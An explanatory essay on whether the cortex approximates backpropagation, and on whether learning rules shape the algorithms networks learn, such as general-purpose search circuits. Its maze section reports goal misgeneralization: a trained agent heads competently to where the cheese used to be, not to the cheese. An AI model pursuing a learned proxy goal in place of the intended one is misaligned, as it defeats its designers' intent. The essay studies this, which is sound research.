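# Backpropagation, learning in the brain, and whether the learning rule shapes the algorithms a network learns

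## What a learning rule is, and what counts as a search circuit

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's error on examples. Nearly all networks now in use are trained using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by passing error signals backward from the output toward the input. Paul Werbos described the method in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

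Brains also learn by changing connections, at the synapses where one neuron passes signals to another. Neuroscientists have long disputed whether the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does anything equivalent to backpropagation. The answer bears on how much the procedure for changing connections affects what a system ends up computing. Two systems that learn the same task from the same experience by different procedures could arrive at the same internal computation, or they could perform equally well using very different computations. Humans are the best-known learning system that can make plans for almost any goal. Treating humans as evidence about what artificial networks will learn means assuming that any difference in procedure does not matter much.

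### Four influences on a trained network

Four things shape what a network becomes. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the network's error in labelling photographs. The data are the examples or situations the network encounters in training. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The learning rule is the procedure that determines how the strength of each connection changes with experience. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness with neural networks, lists these four as the dimensions researchers vary when they use networks to express theories of the brain. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of vision models, lists only the objective, the learning rule and the architecture as the parts that designers specify.

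Once the four are separated, an engineer can hold the photographs, the layers and the objective fixed, swap one learning rule for another, and see what changes. Nobody can do this with a brain, which differs from an artificial network in all four and whose objective is unknown. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain has many objectives, which vary between regions and change as the animal develops. On their account, a region that recognizes faces might first learn to detect two dots above a line, and only later learn finer things such as expressions. If something like this is right, a brain and a network that solve a problem differently may do so because they had different objectives, rather than because of their learning rules.

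The line between a learning rule and an objective is also not always clear. Hebbian plasticity, a well-established form of learning at synapses, adjusts a synapse according to the correlation between the activity of the two neurons it connects. The rule contains no error or stated goal. Yet Marblestone and colleagues note that some versions of it extract the principal components of the input, the few directions along which the input varies most. This is equivalent to minimizing the error in reconstructing the input from a short summary, so these versions in effect optimize an objective that isn't written into the rule.

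### Backpropagation on a chain of two weights

Any learning rule for a network with several layers faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each connection contributed to a good or bad result. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that this is difficult because the effects of changing one synapse pass through everything between it and the output, which can make them hard to predict.

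The smallest network with this problem has an input, one middle unit and an output in a row. The middle unit multiplies the input by a weight w1, and the output unit multiplies the result by a second weight w2. Let the input be 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, so the middle unit has activity 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the target output is 2. A common measure of the error, or loss, is half the squared difference between the output and the target, which is 0.5 here.

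Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It begins at the output and multiplies its way back:

- At the output, the rate is output minus target: 1 − 2 = −1. Raising the output lowers the loss.
- For w2, the rate is the output's −1 times the activity that w2 multiplies: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- At the middle unit, the rate is the output's −1 times the weight that lies between: −1 × 2 = −2.
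- For w1, the rate is the middle unit's −2 times the input: −2 × 1 = −2.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should rise. The gradient for w1 is four times as large because a change in w1 is multiplied by w2, which is 2, while a change in w2 is multiplied by w1, which is only 0.5. The simplest way to update the weights is to subtract a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a step size of 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, which is closer to 2, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.16. Training repeats this over many examples.

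The update to w1 needs the value of w2. If w2 had been −2, the output would have been −1, again too low, but the gradient for w1 would have been +6, so w1 would have had to decrease. A connection with access only to its own input and the fact that the output was too low could change in the right direction only by luck. A computer can read w2 from memory, but a synapse has no obvious way to read the strength of another synapse further along. Neuroscientists call the need for this information weight transport, and it is among the main biological objections to backpropagation.

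A cruder method, which Marblestone and colleagues describe as the "twiddle" algorithm, estimates the same gradients without knowing w2. It nudges one weight, runs the network again, and measures how the error changes. Nudging w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by 0.0198, to 0.4802. That is a rate of −1.98, close to the −2 that backpropagation gave. But twiddling needs an extra run of the network for every weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs to make one update using the full gradient. Backpropagation computes all billion gradients in one forward pass and one backward pass. Much of the debate about brains concerns possible rules between these two, which would avoid weight transport and still learn reasonably fast.

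### From the gradient to the weight change

Backpropagation only computes the gradient. A separate step, the update method, uses the gradient to change the weights. In its general form, this step moves the weights in the downhill direction given by the gradient, sometimes after rescaling the gradient (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*). Machine-learning papers usually call this step the "optimizer", which is awkward here because some of the same literature also uses the word for a system that searches for plans.

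The subtraction in the worked example is the simplest update method, gradient descent. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Adam, another widely used method, rescales each weight's gradient by a running record of how large that gradient has recently been. On the first step, this cancels the gradient's size almost entirely and leaves only its sign, so with a step size of 0.1 Adam would raise both weights by 0.1, to 0.6 and 2.1, and the output would be 1.26. The two methods therefore produce different networks after one step, even though they start from the same network, example and gradient.

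Those differences can persist with more training. Any pair of weights whose product is 2 gives the right answer. Gradient descent, continued in very small steps, ends near w1 = 0.93 and w2 = 2.15, while a method that always moves both weights by equal amounts ends near 0.85 and 2.35. In a chain this small, the two endpoints compute the same function, because only the product matters. In a large network, solutions that agree on all the training data can disagree on new inputs. A learning system's tendency to settle on some of these solutions rather than others is its inductive bias, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that the update method contributes to it, alongside architecture and data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes a similar point about noisy data, where update methods with statistically indistinguishable test errors can still select different functions.

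Pascanu and colleagues also observe that rescaling a gradient changes how the error is attributed to the weights, so the update method is part of credit assignment. It therefore makes sense to treat the learning rule as having two parts, the way the system obtains its gradient (or a substitute for one) and the way it uses that to update the weights. Evidence about one part may not carry over to the other. For example, if replacing SGD with Adam produces a different network, that is evidence about rules that rely on backpropagation, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the gradient itself were only a rough approximation, as it might be in a brain.

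### One teaching signal or many

Credit assignment requires each neuron to receive a teaching signal, which indicates how it should change. A scalar teaching signal is the same for every neuron, like a loudspeaker announcement that the last attempt went well, while a vectorized one differs from neuron to neuron.

If we add a second middle unit to the chain, with an outgoing weight of −1, and the output is still too low by 1, backpropagation gives the first unit a signal of −2 and the second a signal of +1. The first should become more active and the second less, since the second lowers the output. A scalar signal that indicates only that the output is too low doesn't distinguish between the two units. Neurons can still learn from it by a process close to twiddling, in which a neuron's recently active synapses grow stronger when it happens to fire more than usual and the outcome then improves.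 But every other neuron is varying at the same time, so each neuron's contribution is harder to pick out in a larger network.

Francioni and colleagues regard vectorization as a key element of virtually all modern machine-learning algorithms. According to an MIT news article about their work, many neuroscientists doubted that living circuits were precise enough for it. Backpropagation requires vectorized signals, but so do other methods, such as target propagation, which gives each layer a desired activity instead of an error. If experimenters found tailored signals in the cortex, that would count against the loudspeaker picture, but it would not show which vectorized method, if any, the brain uses.

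### What counts as search

A learned algorithm is the computation that a network performs internally after being trained with a learning rule, as distinct from its score on the task. Most interest in whether learning rules matter concerns one kind of learned algorithm, search.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a definition that much later work starts from. A system searches if it looks internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. They stress that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it does not search, because its designer compared the ways of doing so and nothing inside the cap does.

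Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, but the trained network usually does no searching. An image classifier, for example, computes a label from a photograph without searching through alternatives. Designers sometimes build search into a network. TreeQN, a game-playing system that Hubinger and colleagues cite, is built to look ahead through a tree of possible moves. The harder case is a network that was not designed to search but learned to do so in training because it helped with the task.

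A search circuit is a learned part of a network that represents possible actions or states, evaluates them, and uses the result to choose. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) turned much the same idea into a test with three conditions. The system must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They devised the test for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, because the network's skill could have come from "complex learned heuristics" instead of planning. They concluded that the network does plan.

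Search in this sense can be very narrow. A circuit that looks ahead through box-pushing moves may be useless for anything else. General search works across many problems and can be pointed at new goals without retraining. The LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The essay treats being "retargetable" as the important property. A route-finding program is retargetable within its domain because it accepts any start and any destination on the map.

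The same essay describes search as solving smaller problems and building on the answers, rather than listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first work out how to reach Sacramento. People planning a trip to the shops begin with whatever constrains them most, perhaps a full calendar, and fill in the rest later. Each smaller problem has its own goal, so a circuit that accepts any goal can also be used on its own subproblems.

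In the comments below the essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that this definition seems to include a formula for fitting a line to data, which gives the best answer without comparing candidates. Requiring that the circuit evaluate alternatives, as Bush and colleagues do, excludes such formulas. A definition that covered only textbook search methods would be too narrow. *Searching for Search* argues that the space of search algorithms is probably much larger and more flexible than the usual examples suggest, and that nobody understands the general class well. Failing to find a neat tree of moves in a network therefore does not show that the network does no search.

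### A maze whose cheese has moved

Suppose a network controls a mouse in a maze, and the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training. After training, someone moves the cheese without changing the network's weights. The mouse's behavior then depends on what the network learned.

It may have learned stored responses, in effect a table that pairs each training maze with a list of moves. In a familiar maze the mouse would follow the old route to the now-empty corner, and in an unfamiliar one it would soon get stuck. Or it may have learned a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb such as "prefer the passage that leads up or right" and "turn back at a dead end". These work in mazes the mouse has never visited, so it would look skilful but still go to the empty corner.

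johnswentworth points out that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the particular goal. For example, "reduce the straight-line distance to the target" helps with a wide range of targets. A mouse following that rule would often reach the moved cheese, but it would go wrong in a maze where the only route to the cheese begins by leading away from it. A network with a search circuit would handle that maze too. It would represent the squares within reach, follow the passages onward from them, find the one that leads to the cheese, and choose its first step accordingly. If the search were general, it would work for any square specified as the goal, with or without cheese.

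Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for reaching the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and made its way competently to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been in training. This rules out stored responses, because the mazes were new. The network could still have used either heuristics or search, since a network could search very well for the wrong place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied another network from the same project, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese was moved, that network went to the old corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

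Where the mouse heads depends partly on the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem using a similar maze. A training maze fails to distinguish the two goals if every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese. In such a maze, the reward never penalizes corner-seeking. If nearly all the training mazes are like this, a corner-seeking network scores so close to the maximum that training may never correct it. This explains how a network can acquire the wrong goal, but not how it finds its way to that goal.

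Finding out which method is used requires examining internal activity. Bush and colleagues did this for Sokoban by training simple classifiers to read the network's planned moves from its internal activity. They observed these plans change before the network acted, then altered them to see whether its behaviour changed to match. The equivalent in the maze would be to find a representation of the route, change it, and see whether the mouse takes the new route. To test whether the method is general, an investigator would instead change the represented goal and see whether a sensible new route appears without further training.

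People often pass the everyday version of this test. johnswentworth's example is Benito, who set moderation policies for LessWrong and, over a couple of years, also had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, get books shipped abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates, mostly without having done each job before. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast between plants, which run on heuristics that evolution selected, and humans, whose brains also do goal-directed search, though they offer this as an analogy and expect it to break down under close inspection. Human brains somehow come to search for plans in general ways. If they learn to do this by a rule other than backpropagation, would a network trained by backpropagation learn to do it too?

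## The case that cortex approximates backpropagation

That question matters less if the cortex learns by something close to backpropagation. For decades many scientists thought it could not. Francis Crick, the best-known early critic, called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects" in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly argues that the cortex does approximate backpropagation, and that no other account of cortical learning is currently sufficient.

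### Why literal backpropagation looks impossible

The most serious objection is weight transport. In the chain of two weights, updating w1 required the value of w2. A synapse in the brain transmits in only one direction, so an error signal travelling backward needs a separate set of connections. The signal will be right only if each backward connection is as strong as the forward connection it mirrors, but the two are on different neurons and change independently. According to *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019), researchers thought this problem so hard that popular models of brain learning assume random backward weights.

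A second objection concerns timing. Backpropagation needs a forward pass, which stores the activity of every unit, and then a backward pass, which combines those stored values with the error. A layer cannot change until the error has come back through all the layers after it. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this delay "backward locking" in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* and treat it as an engineering problem too, because it stops computers from updating layers in parallel. The difficulty is more basic for an animal, because new sights and sounds keep arriving while its cortex would still be working out what went wrong with the last ones.

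Error signals are also a problem because they can be negative, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. In the example with two middle units, one received an error of −2, which a neuron has no direct way to send. Backpropagation also sends an error back to a unit without changing the unit's activity, whereas feedback connections in the cortex do affect the activity of the neurons they reach. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (Liu and Chen, 2025) adds that backpropagation needs the exact slope of each unit's response at its current level of activity, and that the brain does not appear to compute this slope.

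These objections all apply to backpropagation as a computer carries it out. Some other process might still produce roughly the same weight changes.

### Random feedback

The simplest way around weight transport is to stop requiring the feedback weights to match the forward weights. Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, sends errors backward through fixed random connections.

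Suppose the backward connection in the chain has a strength of 0.5 instead of matching w2, which is 2. The error at the output is still −1, so the middle unit now receives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 instead of −2. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.05 instead of 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.55. The weight w2 still rises to 2.05, because its update depends only on the output error and the middle unit's activity. The output is now about 1.13, compared with 1.435 under backpropagation, so the network is learning in the right direction but more slowly.

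This keeps working in a network where the backward weights are random, and many of them must be badly wrong, because the forward weights gradually come to agree with the feedback. In the chain, each step changes w1 in proportion to the output's shortfall times the feedback weight, and w2 in proportion to the shortfall times w1. While the output is too low, a positive feedback weight pushes w1 upward, and a positive w1 then pushes w2 upward. For very small steps, the feedback weight times w2, minus half the square of w1, stays constant throughout training, so whenever w1 grows in size, w2 has to move in the direction of the feedback weight's sign.

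The effect is clearest when the backward weight starts with the wrong sign. If it is −0.5, the first update lowers w1 and moves the output away from the target. As training continues in very small steps, w1 falls below zero, which makes the middle unit's activity negative and pushes w2 down until it is negative too. The output drops to about −1.3 before it recovers. Training ends near w1 = −1.83 and w2 = −1.09, whose positive product gives the correct output of 2, and w2 now has the same sign as the backward weight.

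A larger network can learn something even if its weight updates only partly match those of backpropagation, because a small step reduces the loss as long as it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction backpropagation would choose.

But neurons cannot take the detour through negative activity. If the middle unit's activity is always positive, w2 will not turn negative while the output is too low, and w1 keeps moving the wrong way. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, saw this kind of failure when they trained a chain of two simulated cortical neurons to copy the behaviour of another chain with fixed weights. In about half their runs with feedback alignment, the random backward weight had the opposite sign to the forward one, so the error signal also had the wrong sign and drove the weights away from their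 targets.

With the original feedback weight of 0.5, training succeeds, but the chain settles near w1 = 0.82 and w2 = 2.43, compared with 0.93 and 2.15 under backpropagation. So a rule can be a workable substitute for backpropagation and still lead to a different solution.

### How well random feedback scales

Feedback alignment does reasonably well on small problems. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modest fully connected network reached 47.9% accuracy with feedback alignment and 50.4% with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The gap is wider on harder problems. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method does poorly on demanding visual tasks such as ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

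Much of the recent work uses a variant called direct feedback alignment. Instead of passing the error back one layer at a time, it sends the output error straight to every layer through that layer's own fixed random connections. This removes the wait for later layers as well as weight transport. Lin and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network (ResNet-32) and a small transformer (ViT-Tiny), dividing each network into modules. They also tested their own nonlinear version. Accuracies are in percent:

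| Network and task | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, 4 modules | 92.2 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, 16 modules | 92.2 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet, 3 modules | 69.2 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet, 3 modules | 73.6 | 0.7 | 66.3 |

With plain direct feedback alignment, the transformer learned almost nothing on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed random matrix that carries the output error back to each layer. In backpropagation, the signal that reaches a layer also depends on the current state of all the layers after it, so the same output error can produce different signals on different images. With a fixed matrix, the same error always produces the same signal, and this simplification gets worse the more layers there are between a unit and the output.

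The nonlinear version gives each module a small helper network that learns to predict the right answer from the module's activity and supplies feedback that varies with the image. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it is hard to count as evidence for random feedback in brains. The helper learns by ordinary gradients, and the signal it sends back depends on its own forward weights, so it still needs weight transport, on a smaller scale. The network also still uses full backpropagation within each module. On CIFAR-10, plain direct feedback alignment lost another twelve points without that help, when the modules shrank to single layers.

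*Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon et al., 2026) also closed much of the gap on modern architectures by adjusting the feedback weights to follow an estimate of the true gradient. Both improvements abandon fixed random feedback, and the methods that have scaled so far use feedback that changes along with the network.

### Errors as changes in activity

Feedback alignment does little to answer the other two objections, since it still needs a signed error that stays separate from activity. Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2020 that feedback connections in the cortex might change the activity of lower layers instead of sending errors. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this feedback would then serve as the error. A synapse could use that difference because both activity levels occur in its own neuron.

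Equilibrium propagation (Scellier and Bengio, 2017) is a precise version of this idea. The network's connections run both ways, so its activity takes time to settle. In the free phase, the network receives an input and settles on an answer. In the second phase, a weak signal nudges the output toward the correct answer, the nudge spreads backward, and the network settles again. Each weight then changes by the sending unit's activity times the shift in the receiving unit's activity.

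The two-weight chain shows why the shift approximates the gradient. In the free phase, the middle unit settles at 0.5 and the output at 1. In the second phase, a backward connection of strength 2 returns the remaining error to the middle unit, scaled by a nudge strength of 0.01. The middle unit becomes slightly more active, which raises the output and shrinks the error, and the unit settles at about 0.5192. Dividing the rise of 0.0192 by the nudge strength gives 1.92. Backpropagation gave a signal of −2, meaning that the unit should become more active by an amount proportional to 2. The approximation improves as the nudge gets weaker, because a stronger nudge shrinks the error more while the network is settling. A nudge ten times stronger gives only 1.43.

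No neuron here has to represent a negative number, since the error appears as a rise or fall in ordinary activity. But the method does not solve weight transport. The calculation gave the right answer because the backward connection had the same strength as w2. With a backward strength of 0.5, the shift would have been about a quarter as large, as in feedback alignment.

Equilibrium propagation is also slow and often unstable, because a network may need dozens or hundreds of steps to settle. Liu and Chen found that weakening the feedback connections makes networks settle much faster, and that adding connections that skip layers keeps the weakened signals from dying out in deep networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network with three hidden layers reached 98.36% accuracy, the same as backpropagation. Training took a little over two minutes, compared with 24 seconds for backpropagation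 and more than eight hours for an earlier version of the method. Their main comparisons used backward weights equal to the forward ones, and they tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### O'Reilly's prediction cycle

The temporal-derivative model, which O'Reilly has developed since the 1990s, uses the same kind of difference but ties it to a particular brain circuit. In this model, the cortex predicts what will happen next, and what actually happens serves as the correct answer that a teacher would otherwise supply.

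The circuit runs through the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Pulvinar neurons receive many connections of ordinary strength from layer 6 of higher cortical areas. They also receive a few very strong ones, sometimes only one per neuron, from layer 5 of lower areas, where certain cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are silent in between.

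O'Reilly proposes that the layer 6 inputs carry a prediction to the pulvinar while the bursting cells are quiet. The burst then replaces this prediction with something close to a copy of the lower area's activity. In the visual system, for example, the primary visual area, V1, would provide the outcome to compare with predictions from the next area, V2. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

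The pulvinar passes on the prediction and then the outcome, without subtracting one from the other, and its connections back to the cortex spread both to the areas that made the prediction. If the outcome differs from the prediction, activity changes throughout the network, and the change in each neuron approximates its share of the error. The second half of a rhythm that the cortex and thalamus already have therefore serves as the separate backward phase that looked so implausible.

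A synapse still has to detect the shift, and O'Reilly suggests that it compares two running averages of the same activity, one fast and one slow. Suppose activity rises from 20 spikes a second during the prediction to 40 during the outcome. By the end, the fast average might be 38 and the slow one 30, and the difference of +8 would strengthen the synapse. If activity had fallen, the difference would be negative and the synapse would weaken. Steady activity at any level would leave the synapse unchanged.

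Two enzymes that respond to the same calcium signal, CaMKII and DAPK1, may compute the two averages. They compete, with CaMKII strengthening the synapse and DAPK1 weakening it. The scheme works only if CaMKII follows the calcium signal faster than DAPK1 does. O'Reilly states this as a condition, although a slice experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) produced the pattern of changes that the model predicts.

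Because the error is a change in activity over time, the model doesn't need separate neurons for activity and error. O'Reilly regards this as its main advantage over models with dedicated error neurons, including classic predictive coding, because he thinks cortical connections are so dense that it would be hard to keep the two signals apart. But the model depends on the two-way connections between cortical areas to assign credit correctly. As in equilibrium propagation, the signal a neuron receives from above is proportional to the strength of the backward connection. The more closely backward strengths match forward ones, the more closely the model follows the gradient.

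### Errors in a separate part of the cell

Another family of models separates activity from error by placing them in different parts of a single neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main cells of the cortex, receive signals through two sets of branches. The basal dendrites, near the cell body, receive much of the input from lower areas. The apical dendrite extends toward the surface of the cortex, where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. In principle, the cell body's activity could represent what the neuron is responding to, while signals in the apical dendrite represent how the neuron should change.

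For this to work, the apical dendrite has to respond only to errors, not to all input from the layer above. In the microcircuit model that Gierlich and colleagues used, nearby inhibitory neurons learn to match the activity of the layer above and cancel its input to the apical dendrite. When the layer above is as active as expected, excitation and inhibition balance, leaving no net signal in the dendrite. In the two-weight chain, the feedback connection might deliver 2 × 1 = 2 units of excitation, and an inhibitory neuron 2 units of inhibition. If an outside signal then nudges the output from 1 to 1.1, the excitation rises to 2.2 while the inhibition stays at 2. The remaining 0.2 causes the synapses near the cell body to strengthen. It equals the nudge of 0.1 multiplied by w2, as backpropagation requires.

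Burst models encode the teaching signal in the pattern of spikes. Pyramidal neurons sometimes fire several spikes in rapid succession, and feedback to the apical dendrite can make these bursts more likely. BurstProp, one such model, counts each single spike or burst as one event. The rate of events carries the neuron's activity up to the next layer, while the share of events that are bursts carries the teaching signal. If a fifth of a neuron's events are normally bursts, feedback that raises the share to a third strengthens the neuron's recently active input synapses, and feedback that lowers it to a tenth weakens them. Because the share can move above or below its baseline, it can represent both positive and negative errors. The neuron can also keep responding to the world while it learns.

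Liao and colleagues call this an elegant solution but note that nobody has firmly established that bursts carry errors in the brain. They also worry that models that rely on small nudges to dendrites may not distinguish teaching signals from other fluctuations in activity. Some dendritic models need each inhibitory neuron in one layer to correspond to a particular pyramidal neuron in the next, and it isn't clear how a growing brain would set up this pairing.

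### Feedback pathways that organise themselves

Most of these proposals work better when backward connections match forward ones, so it matters whether synapses could produce that match themselves. Akrout and colleagues tested a rule that Kolen and Pollack had proposed in 1994. If a forward weight and its backward partner receive the same change at each step, and both also decay by the same small fraction, any initial difference between them fades. With a decay of 1% per step, a forward weight that starts at 2 and a backward weight that starts at 0.5 would differ by 0.55 after 100 steps and by 0.01 after 500. Akrout and colleagues also designed a "weight mirror", a circuit that learns backward weights in a separate phase by sending noise through the forward ones. With either mechanism, networks learned ImageNet almost as well as with backpropagation.

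This 2019 result is one of the strongest in favour of the idea that cortex approximates backpropagation, because it shows that copying weights is unnecessary even on a demanding task. But Gierlich and colleagues object that the Kolen-Pollack rule assumes identical changes at two different synapses, which is biologically unrealistic because no two neurons or synapses are exactly alike.

Their own rule, Spike-based Alignment Learning, lets each synapse estimate the mismatch from spike timing. Suppose two neurons, A and B, connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is stronger than the one back. Then B tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Both synapses can detect this imbalance because each is exposed to both neurons' spikes. Under the rule, a synapse weakens when its input spike comes just before the receiving neuron's spike and strengthens when the order is reversed,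 which is the opposite of the usual Hebbian pattern. The stronger connection produces more of the spike pairs that weaken it, so the two strengths drift toward their average. If only the backward synapse follows the rule, its strength moves toward that of the forward synapse, which remains free to learn the task.

The neurons have to fire somewhat at random for this to work, because otherwise the timing of their spikes would carry too little information about weak connections. The University of Bern's press release on the work, *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), presents this use of noise as the central idea.

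In the simulated chain of two neurons, the rule worked in cases where feedback alignment failed. When the backward weight began with the wrong sign, the first forward weight moved the wrong way for about five passes through the data. Once the backward weight changed sign, the forward weight reached its target. On three image datasets, networks using the rule scored above feedback alignment and slightly above two other methods for matching weights, but below backpropagation. In these image experiments, however, a conventional network learned the task by ordinary gradient descent, while a separate spiking network adjusted the backward weights between training rounds, and only for the last three layers. The results show that spike timing can produce useful backward weights, but not that a whole deep network of spiking neurons can learn by local rules.

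The Bern rule matches the strengths of connections between neurons that are already paired. Liao and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes Liu Ziyin, Tomaso Poggio and Mark Harnett, ask how the neurons become paired. They argue that most biologically plausible models explain how a given circuit could learn but not how a brain could build it. They consider a model more plausible the more of its machinery can form without a designer.

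The model has two streams of neurons, one carrying signals up from the senses and the other carrying errors down. Four sets of connections, initially random, link successive layers: up the first stream, down the second, and across between them in both directions. Signals that cross between the streams affect learning but do not drive activity, which keeps errors from interfering with perception. All four sets follow essentially the same rule. Each connection changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the signal the receiving neuron gets from the other stream, and it slowly decays.

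Liao and colleagues proved that, when the streams are well aligned, each forward weight change equals the change from stochastic gradient descent multiplied by a matrix, plus a decay term. The matrix changes as the network learns but never reverses the direction of the gradient. In effect, the circuit performs gradient descent with a step size that differs by direction. This resembles a change of update method, so the network could settle on different solutions than ordinary gradient descent would find.

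The paper acknowledges a gap in its proof. The proof shows that the connections between the streams must come to match each other, but not that the upward and downward pathways must align. The pathways usually did align when training went well, but in one run with four hidden layers, the misalignment grew and training failed.

The experiments are encouraging but small. Fully connected networks with this circuit scored slightly higher than those trained with backpropagation on six of seven image datasets, and within 0.05 points on the seventh, after a search over 64 combinations of learning rates. All four sets of connections had to learn for the network to do well. When only the upward connections learned, it did no better on CIFAR-10 than a linear model. Networks did best when the downward stream had five to eight times as many weights as the upward one. Liao and colleagues relate this to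 the visual system, where the thalamus receives roughly ten times as many connections from V1 as from the eye. But the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 52%, while the convolutional networks that Lin and colleagues trained with backpropagation reached 81% to 92% on the same images. It is not yet clear whether the circuit would still outperform backpropagation in networks accurate enough for the comparison to matter.

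The circuit also assumes from the start that the streams are separate. Liao and colleagues argue that stable perception requires this separation and that it is simple enough for genes to specify. O'Reilly doubts that the cortex has separate channels for activity and error at all. Anatomical experiments could help settle this disagreement. Liao and colleagues suggest testing which of the four kinds of connection exist in a given brain region and which change with learning.

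### From machines to cortex

O'Reilly argues that a sufficient theory must identify a learning method powerful enough for human-level intelligence, a circuit that could carry it out, and a chemical mechanism at the synapse, and concludes that only the temporal-derivative model meets all three requirements. The argument relies mostly on the first. Backpropagation trains large language models and essentially every other powerful neural network, and researchers have spent decades on alternatives without replacing it, so O'Reilly calls the matter "an open-and-shut case". In O'Reilly's view, Hebbian learning fails because it picks up only local patterns of which neurons are active together, and there is no reason to expect it to train a network with many layers. The cortex is such a network and learns very well, so O'Reilly infers that it must use some form of backpropagation.

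The argument is persuasive as an inference to the best available explanation. It is stronger than it was in 1989, when the main evidence for backpropagation came from small networks and nobody had a good answer to the weight transport problem. Akrout and colleagues have since shown that learned feedback can come close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet, and several of the models above show how a neuron could receive a signed error without firing at a negative rate. Anyone who now says that the cortex cannot approximate backpropagation has to explain what is wrong with these results and models.

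But the evidence that backpropagation scales comes from exact gradients. The theory says that the cortex uses an approximation, which may not scale even though exact backpropagation does. Direct feedback alignment is also an approximation, and a transformer trained with it reached only 0.7% accuracy on ImageNet. O'Reilly's simulations with spiking neurons on cognitive tasks show that the temporal-derivative model can learn, but not that it scales as backpropagation does. Scaling is evidence for the model only if the model itself is shown to scale, and so far no proposal with a detailed cortical circuit has been shown to do so.

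The long search for alternatives to backpropagation may be weak evidence about how brains learn, because engineers looked for methods that work well on digital computers, which can easily copy a weight from one place to another and pause one computation to run another. A method suited to slow, noisy neurons that all run at once might perform poorly on those computers and still work well in a brain. In an interview with Michalowski (2026) in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Liao makes the related point that the success of current AI does not mean that brains learn in the same way. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the group in Bern, said that the goal of its method is to understand how a network can learn when each connection uses only the information available to it, not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers.

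The cortex may not need to assign credit across as many layers as a large artificial network does, either. If Marblestone and colleagues are right that different brain regions have different objectives, many error signals would start close to the synapses they have to reach. Lin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this would make a poor rule more useful, since direct feedback alignment did much better when it had to reach only four modules and ordinary gradients did the rest. A cortex organised this way could learn with a rule that would fail to train a deep network from a single error at the output. This possibility makes the cortex's ability to learn hard things weaker evidence that it follows the gradient closely, although the cortex would still need some way to assign credit within each region.

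The argument is strongest against learning rules with no credit assignment, and much weaker as a way to choose between methods of assigning credit. O'Reilly accepts part of this, conceding in the paper's conclusion that the strongest constraint is computational and that more experiments are essential for deciding between the possible circuits and synaptic mechanisms.

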